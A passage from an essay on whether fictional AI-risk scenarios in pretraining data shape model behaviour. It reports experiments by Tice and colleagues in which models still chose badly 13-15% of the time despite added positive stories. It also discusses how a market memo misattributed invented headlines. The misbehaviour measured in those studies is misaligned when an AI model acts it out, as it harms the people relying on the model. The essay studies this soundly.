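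Novelists and forecasters don't have to write the helpful stories either. AI models can produce them by the million, and a group called Hyperstition has already curated hundreds of thousands for some of the experiments by Tice and colleagues. Developers can also add them late in training. A model given about 500 million tokens of good examples at the very end of pretraining chose badly 15% of the time after post-training, compared with 13% when the examples appeared throughout. If people who write risk scenarios switched to happy endings for the sake of the models, officials would get a misleading picture of the danger, and the models would improve little beyond what developers could achieve anyway.

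On this evidence, authors who think a risk is real should keep describing it, and developers should take responsibility for what their models learn from it. The market reaction calls for a smaller change. Citrini Research could have made the same argument without attributing invented headlines to real news agencies or predicting that particular shares would fall. Using made-up companies wouldn't have made the memo impossible to check, either. *AI 2027* forecast the revenue of a fictional company, OpenBrain, and that forecast could still be graded.
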